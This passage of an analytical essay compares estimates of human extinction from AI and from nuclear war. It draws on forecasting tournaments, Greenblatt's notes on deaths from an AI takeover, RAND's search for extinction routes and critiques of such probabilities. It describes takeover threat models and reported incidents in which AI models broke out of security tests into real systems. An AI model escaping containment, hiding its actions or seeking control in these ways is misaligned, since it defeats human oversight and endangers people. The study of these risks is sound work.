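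Hubinger was talking about future systems, and *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered current risks low. His figure is still at least nine times the 1.1% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction by 2050, and it covers a much shorter period.

Other well-known estimates are harder to compare with his. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction, a lasting dictatorship or a disaster that most people survive. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano wrote that if people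 lost control of a superintelligence, "most people could die", which describes a catastrophe but leaves open whether humanity would go extinct.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the risk of "annihilation" at 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer who no longer works for a laboratory, has put the risk of extinction at 10–20%. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

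Some people in the industry reject the ranking. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the worries as "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*).

People who build these systems know things that outsiders don't, so their fears deserve attention. But a handful of quotations doesn't show how common those fears are, because a laboratory employee who thinks the chance is 0.1% has little reason to announce it, and few reporters would repeat it.

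The word "catastrophe" causes confusion because studies set different thresholds for it. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that this meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single computer failure would therefore qualify if it caused more than $100 billion in losses. The XPT's threshold was about 800 million deaths.

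### From catastrophe to extinction

The XPT used the same two thresholds for AI and nuclear war, so it best shows why extinction estimates for AI are higher. The last column of the table below is the median extinction estimate divided by the median catastrophe estimate.

| Group | Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
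| Superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear experts | Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| AI experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. They ranked AI higher as an extinction risk only because they thought an AI catastrophe was nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction.

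The experts' estimates follow a similar pattern, except that they are higher for AI than for nuclear war on both questions. Each group was judging its own subject, which might have inflated both sets of estimates. But the tournament's nuclear and biological experts together gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI, well above the 0.55% the nuclear experts gave for extinction from nuclear war.

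Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median estimate for catastrophe gives only a rough guide to the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.04% and 0.1%, respectively. The first thinks a catastrophe would have a 50% chance of ending in extinction, and the other two think it would have a 1% chance. The ratio of their medians, 0.1% to 4%, is 2.5%, which none of them believes.

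The medians could also have been quite different with another sample of similar people. Grace and her colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.10–0.75% for the superforecasters' AI extinction median and 0.49–10% for the AI experts'. Dividing those limits by the catastrophe medians gives extinction-to-catastrophe ratios of 5–35% for the superforecasters and 4–83% for the AI experts. The AI experts' ratio might therefore be no higher than the nuclear experts' 7%. The gap between the superforecasters' AI and nuclear ratios is more secure, since even 5% is more than twice their nuclear ratio.

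LEAP used a better method. The institute calculated the share of total catastrophe risk that each expert attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares, which was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Applying this method to the XPT's individual answers on extinction and catastrophe would avoid the problem with the three forecasters.

The superforecasters' medians imply that the share of AI catastrophes ending in extinction also rises steeply over time, from 1% by 2030 to 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. The forecasters seem to have expected early disasters to involve much weaker systems than later ones.

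In the follow-up project, the concerned experts gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years, and a 20% chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI. The sceptics gave 1% and 0.12%. The second figure is 63% of the first for the concerned experts and 12% for the sceptics, so the two sides disagreed about how a disaster would end as well as whether one would happen.

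### Why AI might leave no survivors

Distance, stored food and scattered settlements are good protection against a hazard that does not react, such as soot from a nuclear war, but much weaker protection against a hostile and capable AI system. In the worst nuclear famine studied, Australia's wheat harvest hardly changes and nearly all the soot is gone after ten years, so people in Tasmania would only need to survive until then. An AI system could search for survivors, respond to whatever they did to protect themselves, and still be a threat after ten years.

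An AI system could kill people without being hostile to them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt imagines AI systems that seize effectively all power and then expand industry across the planet. They might boil the oceans or destroy the living world for energy and materials, and people would die as a by-product, even in a refuge as remote as Tasmania.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that most takeovers would leave some people alive. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use, so the AI would need to care about them only very slightly. He estimates about an 85% chance that it would care at least that much, and about a 20% chance that such slight concern would not be enough, for example because the AI might be in too much of a hurry or competing with other AIs.

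Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes over. He gets this by adding about 15% from industrial expansion, 4% from AI systems whose goals include killing people, and 5% from the fight for control, then rounding. He expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average. He describes these figures as quick guesses.

Greenblatt's 25% matches the XPT experts' ratio, but his is the chance of extinction given an AI takeover, which might kill almost nobody, while theirs is the chance of extinction given a disaster that has already killed a tenth of humanity. Among takeovers in which industrial expansion kills a large share of people, he expects about three in five to kill everyone, a much higher proportion than the experts' 25%.

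If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction through takeover within a decade implies at least a 40% chance of takeover. The chance of takeover would probably have to be higher, because Greenblatt's estimate includes extinctions up to 300 years later.

Two readers of his post were more pessimistic than he was. One put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the usual result of a takeover. The other thought outcomes in the middle were unlikely, because people would fight back and either win early or lose everything. He compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Some XPT forecasters, by contrast, argued that extinction was unlikely because millions of people live in very remote places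 and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

An engineered disease falls somewhere between soot and a hostile AI. It can reach places no one would bomb, but it does not search for people, so an island that closed its ports in time might escape. Someone who wanted to kill everyone could make isolation less reliable by releasing several diseases in many places. The XPT's ratios of 18% and 25% probably combine a lower figure for misuse with a higher one for takeover, though the questions did not separate the two.

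### A capacity that nobody has observed

Sceptics answer that the argument assumes its most important claim, that an AI system could defeat every government and then find, outlast or destroy everyone who is left. No existing system has shown anything close to this ability. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control and would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

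People worried about AI catastrophe point to July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes security researcher Artem Dinaburg as saying that these have "generally been security incidents". Anthropic at first mainly blamed its test set-up. After finding a fourth case in September, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

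These incidents are fairly good evidence that AI systems can get past barriers and do things nobody asked them to do. But breaking into a company's servers is an early step in the argument. The high ratio for AI depends on the last step, killing the last few thousand people, and the incidents provide almost no evidence about whether a system could do that.

The lack of observations is not strong evidence of safety, because the warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter either, but researchers have tested parts of that theory by tracking wildfire smoke into the stratosphere and measuring how much cold kills a crop. No comparable test exists for what a superhuman AI system would do to people in remote places such as Tasmania.

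A sceptic can therefore accept that such a system is possible and still estimate a much lower ratio. Suppose one AI catastrophe in ten involves a system able to hunt down survivors, and half of those end in extinction. Suppose 2% of the other AI catastrophes end in extinction, the same share as for nuclear catastrophes. These invented figures give a ratio of about 7% instead of 18%. Given the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe, the chance of extinction from AI would then be about 0.14%, still roughly twice their figure for nuclear war. The two risks would be equal if only about 3% of AI catastrophes involved such a system.

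## What the nuclear record suggests about the calibration of AI estimates

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody can check this for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave nobody to record it. Survival since 1983 is weak evidence. Someone who put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 1% a year would still have given humanity a 65% chance of avoiding it until 2026, so 43 years without extinction favour a forecaster who said "almost zero" by only about three to two. Those years are no evidence for or against the 1983 claim, which was about what would follow a large nuclear war, because no such war has happened.

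The nuclear record can therefore show how people revised their judgments, but not whether the revised figures are right. Scientists' warnings of extinction became less severe after others checked the work, but that alone may not justify lowering today's AI estimates before similar checks.

### Whether alarm shrinks under scrutiny

This lesson has some support. Thompson and Schneider dropped the extinction claim within three years, and nearly every estimate of extinction risk since 2008 has been 1% or lower. But over the longer history, estimates of the physical harm from a nuclear war rose about as often as they fell.

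| When | Revision | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | The danger to ozone from nuclear fireballs becomes public | Up |
| 1982 | Smaller warheads turn out to threaten ozone much less | Down |
| 1982–83 | Scientists notice the smoke from burning cities | Up |
| 1984–86 | Three-dimensional models find milder cold on coasts and in winter | Down |
| 2007 | Newer models keep soot in the air for years | Up |
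| 2014–21 | Models show soot destroying ozone by heating the stratosphere | Up |
| 2018 | Los Alamos finds that little soot rises above the weather | Down, but disputed |
| 2019 | Soot particles that grow fall out sooner | Slightly down |

Estimates of the chance of extinction fell and stayed low. The physics doesn't explain why, since existential risk researchers did not raise their estimates when simulations in 2007 showed longer nuclear winters. These researchers were mostly different people from the scientists of 1983, and they asked who would survive rather than how cold it would get. Few individuals are on record as changing their minds. Sagan still defended the 1983 wording in 1986, and Toon, another of the TTAPS scientists, still takes extinction seriously.

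The nuclear record is a weaker guide to AI risk estimates because the low estimates of extinction from nuclear war rest on reasons for survival that apply much less to a hostile AI system.

The nuclear record also does not show how much to cut AI estimates. The 1983 paper gave no probability to compare with Ord's one in a thousand. If it had given 10%, the estimate would have fallen a hundredfold, and the same cut would take the AI experts' 3% down to 0.03%. If it had given 0.5%, the estimate would have fallen fivefold, and the 3% would become 0.6%. Part of any fall may reflect a safer world, since the United States and Russia now have about a fifth of the warheads they had in 1983. A warning that persuades people to reduce a danger can look exaggerated afterwards, though it is hard to tell how much warnings of nuclear winter contributed to the reduction in warheads.

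Anyone who expects AI estimates to be lower in ten years should lower their own now, and would then have no reason to expect a further fall. The lesson drawn from the nuclear record is therefore that first warnings of extinction are too high on average. The nuclear record can't establish this, because it is a single case in which the first warnings gave no numerical probability and no outcome has shown whether they were too high.

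### How the two dangers differ

Everyone agrees that nuclear weapons exist and work, so the argument in 1983 was about what would happen if someone used them. With AI, people also disagree about whether anyone will build a system able to overpower humanity, which is a reason to assign a lower probability to an AI warning than to an equally well-argued nuclear one.

Other differences point the other way. The world has about 12,000 warheads, and each can burn only a limited area, so researchers can work out a worst case and ask who would survive it. AI has no similar stock to count, its capabilities have grown quickly, and we can't infer the limits of later systems from those of today's. That uncertainty widens the range of reasonable estimates, including at the high end.

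AI forecasts also include a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster. That effort is harder to separate from the danger than an attempt to deflect an asteroid would be, because companies want controllable systems for ordinary commercial reasons, and some safety work would happen even if nobody feared extinction. A 3% estimate could mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but people will probably deal with it.

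The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* instead compares AI to the uncertain, spreading disruption of a nuclear winter rather than the sudden destruction of a nuclear war, and gives disinformation and political polarisation as examples. The comparison fits some of the harm AI already does, but it doesn't help much in estimating the chance of extinction, because researchers expect people to survive a nuclear winter for reasons unrelated to disinformation.

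### Thorstad's case for starting low

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued for several years that existential risk researchers exaggerate risks, sometimes by orders of magnitude. His argument does not depend on the nuclear record. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) argues that it is implausible, before looking at the evidence, that AI poses a large existential risk in the near future, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change that.

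Defenders often reply that they don't need to show the danger is likely, because even a 1% chance of losing a vast future matters enormously. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and thinks 1% is far too much to assume without an argument. He argues that anyone can invent a future with huge stakes, such as one in which someone ties everybody up and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. He would put the chance of that below one in 10^100. Most such predictions exclude one another, and at most a hundred mutually exclusive predictions can have a 1% chance each, so he treats a tiny probability as the default.

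Richard Chappell, another philosopher, replied under the post that people start with different views of what is implausible. He thinks Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as neutral and require everyone else to argue against it. Chappell also thinks Thorstad is too confident about the limits of future technology.

Thorstad is right that a numerical estimate needs an argument, but compulsory carols are a poor comparison for AI. Unlike compulsory carols, AI that outperforms people at most tasks is something several of the world's richest companies are trying to build.

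The evidence needed to reach the AI experts' 3% depends on the starting estimate. The fossil record suggests that natural causes have at most about a 0.1% chance of ending the species in a century. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence that favours the danger by about 31 to 1 to reach 3%, which is a lot but not absurd. According to a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Thorstad put the overall chance of the disaster in Carlsmith's argument at 0.00002%, or one in five million, while Carlsmith put it at about 5%. Getting from Thorstad's figure to 3% would take evidence of about 150,000 to 1.

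A person can reach an extremely confident-looking figure like one in five million without being very sure of any single step, since multiplying six steps with a chance of about 8% each is enough. But errors in the steps tend to go together. Someone who underestimates how capable AI will become may well underestimate the chances of most of the later steps too. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead making a similar point about humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years. He thinks either a very high or a very low probability would be overconfident.

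### Whether AI figures are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use any of the published estimates, because nobody can justify them to a sceptic. They don't offer a lower estimate of their own.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction rest on personal judgment, because there are no similar past events to count and no trusted theory to calculate from. Scientists do have such a theory for asteroids, and part of their calculation uses data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin farming. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

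By this standard, nuclear extinction falls somewhere between asteroids and AI. Physics covers soot and cooling fairly well, but estimates of the chance of war and the behaviour of survivors depend on judgment as much as any estimate about AI does.

We can't use track records to tell which forecasters to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing reliably that the other was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule penalizes underestimates heavily, with an infinite penalty for giving an event zero chance if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of the range.

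Because the outcomes of forecasts for 2100 could not be known in time, the XPT rewarded long-range forecasters partly for how well they predicted other people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the published medians now give everyone an obvious answer to copy. Forecasts in later tournaments could therefore agree more closely even if forecasters had learned nothing new.

All this shows that high figures could be badly inflated without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are inflated, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and worried people are more likely to take up this kind of forecasting. They leave out possible reasons for underestimation because they argue that anyone who wants to restrict AI has the burden of proof. That may be a reasonable rule for governments, but it doesn't help estimate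 the size of the risk.

One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two writers could know that restricting AI development is likely to increase it, as they say. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and had worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, defends the use of numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer. She points out that people still have to judge the risk of nuclear escalation, which also has almost no past cases. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some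 well-known outlets were predicting that Russia wouldn't invade, as it did on 24 February.

That makes forecasting look good, but troops were gathering at the border and everyone would soon learn the answer. Hickman's hypothetical example about AI is more revealing, partly because it contains a mistake. She imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, which this person gives a 1% chance. Multiplying the last two numbers gives a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe from that route alone, ten times the person's original estimate for all routes. Readers could not have caught the mistake if she had written "very unlikely" instead of using numbers.

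*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned of danger without data from large statistical trials. It argues that decision-makers have to use rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is also an option. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that policy doesn't need an agreed figure, because governments have made nuclear policy since 1945 without agreeing on the probability of nuclear war, let alone of extinction. But officials who decide how many warheads to keep are still acting on some view of the danger, whether or not they write it down.

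### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. The researchers gave no probability but looked for ways it could happen, much as Martin had asked in the 1980s how exactly a nuclear war would kill the last survivors. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician doubted the danger and began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". The team asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

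| Method | RAND's finding |
|---|---|
| Launching all the world's nuclear weapons | Would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population |
| Releasing engineered diseases | Plausible, if the AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Speeding up ordinary climate change | Would not cause extinction, since people could move, even to the poles |
| Making much stronger greenhouse gases | A few hundred million tonnes could leave nowhere on Earth habitable |

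RAND also found that nuclear war would fall short of extinction, even with an AI attacker trying to cause the worst result. If AI chose the targets with the most fuel, the fires would still produce less soot than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The Existential Risk Observatory's critical reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, notes that the full report takes seriously the risk that AI could deceive people with authority over nuclear weapons or gain control of the weapons itself. Either would raise the chance of a nuclear war, but not the chance that such a war would kill everyone.

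A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected. An AI system would also need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, be able to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and be able to carry on without human support. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident.

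The team began as sceptics and ended by describing two possible routes, so the study did not confirm their hypothesis very well. But hardly any scenario could meet the standard set by the word "conclusively". Almost any scenario could meet the standard the biologists used in 1983, "cannot be excluded", so neither wording indicates much about the probability.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, objected that an AI system would not need to kill everyone at once. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI system that took control in a similar way, it argued, could cause extinction later by any means. One reader replied that RAND had deliberately studied only methods of killing everyone.

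The objection is a good one, because communities that hide from a disease are much less safe if whoever released it governs the planet. But the risk then depends on whether an AI system could take control and what it would do afterward, which are also uncertain. Greenblatt guessed that only about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, and the surrender of the Netherlands doesn't help us judge whether that is too low.

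### Correcting for arguments that may be wrong

RAND's case for nuclear survival could contain a mistake, as could any of the others. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what this does to a very small probability. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the figure holds only if their argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for a sound argument. Then

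P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first part is the experts' figure, slightly reduced. The second is the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is wrong.

Suppose an argument implies that the chance of extinction from nuclear war is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the argument is wrong, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is. The case where the argument is right adds about 0.001% to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 0.05%. The total is therefore about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

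A 1% chance of a mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all of them faced as much scrutiny as the leading journals, and many papers with serious errors stay in print. Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Studies of nuclear war before 1982 left out the smoke from burning cities.

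The 5% is much harder to defend, and Ord and colleagues accept that this is usually the hardest number to estimate. Humanity could survive even if an argument for its survival is wrong, for example if New Zealand's harvests fail but Australia's don't. If the 5% were 0.1%, the total would be only 0.002%.

Several independent arguments also leave less room for error than one. Physicists who defended the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, and that if they didn't, the dangerous kind would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The case that humanity would survive a nuclear war is a little like this, since stored food could help if harvests failed, but a long enough winter would ruin harvests and outlast the stored food.

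Ord's reason for not going much below one in a thousand for nuclear war in *The Precipice* seems to have been of this kind.

The same formula limits very high figures, as Ord and colleagues point out. These examples use invented numbers.

| What the argument gives | Chance that it is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9.95% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 5.05% |
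| 99% | 20% | 5% | 80% |

Some people think superintelligent AI is nearly certain to kill everyone. To put the probability at 99%, they have to be almost certain of a long argument about systems nobody has built. That seems as overconfident as Grilo's estimate of a few in a trillion for the risk of extinction from nuclear war.

General doubt about everyone's reasoning raises the lowest nuclear estimates a great deal but lowers the usual AI estimates only a little. Someone who thinks the case for a 10% AI risk is as likely to be wrong as right still ends up with about 5%, and would have to be at least 99% sure the argument is wrong to get down to 0.1%. A sceptic who wants to cut the AI estimates that far has to show what is wrong with the argument.

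### How the forecasters did on shorter questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 short-range XPT questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Both groups underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the chances they had assigned to what happened.

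| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results favour the experts as judges of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 they would imply if they were independent, because the same burst of progress lay behind all of them. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate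 on hydrogen.

The superforecasters' mistake about AI matters for their extinction figure because that figure partly reflected doubt that very capable AI would come soon. But correcting the timing would probably close only part of the gap with the experts, because the superforecasters still gave a lower figure when they assumed advanced AI by 2070.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks, so the results don't show whether to trust the people who said 0.01% or those who said 10%. The short-range questions were also a weak test of skill with rare events. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. More questions resolve in 2030, including some on deaths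 from nuclear weapons. Unless someone uses such a weapon, everyone who gave a low probability will mostly score well on those, whether it was 1% or one in a million.

### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than anything the forecasters know. When the XPT's organisers asked the public for odds and gave examples of rare events, instead of asking for a percentage, the median estimate of extinction risk was 750,000 times smaller. Climate scientists' disagreements about nuclear winter all involve far smaller factors.

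The organisers introduced the odds and the examples together, so either could have caused the difference. Asking for a percentage encourages people to choose a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1. Listing very rare events, such as deaths by lightning, encourages them to place extinction somewhere among those events. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and had thought about the subject longer, so the wording probably affects them less. But the organisers did not run the same comparison on them, and an effect one ten-thousandth as large would still change an answer 75-fold.

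Oman gave his answer as odds and the tournament used percentages, which might explain some of the gap between his estimate and the much higher one that the superforecasters' figures imply. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Oman and the superforecasters were considering different wars.

The ranking of AI above nuclear war may be more reliable than either estimate. The superforecasters answered both questions in the same format, so if using percentages inflated both estimates by the same factor, they would still consider AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But percentages probably inflate the smallest probabilities most, in which case the forecasters believe the gap is wider than the published figures show.
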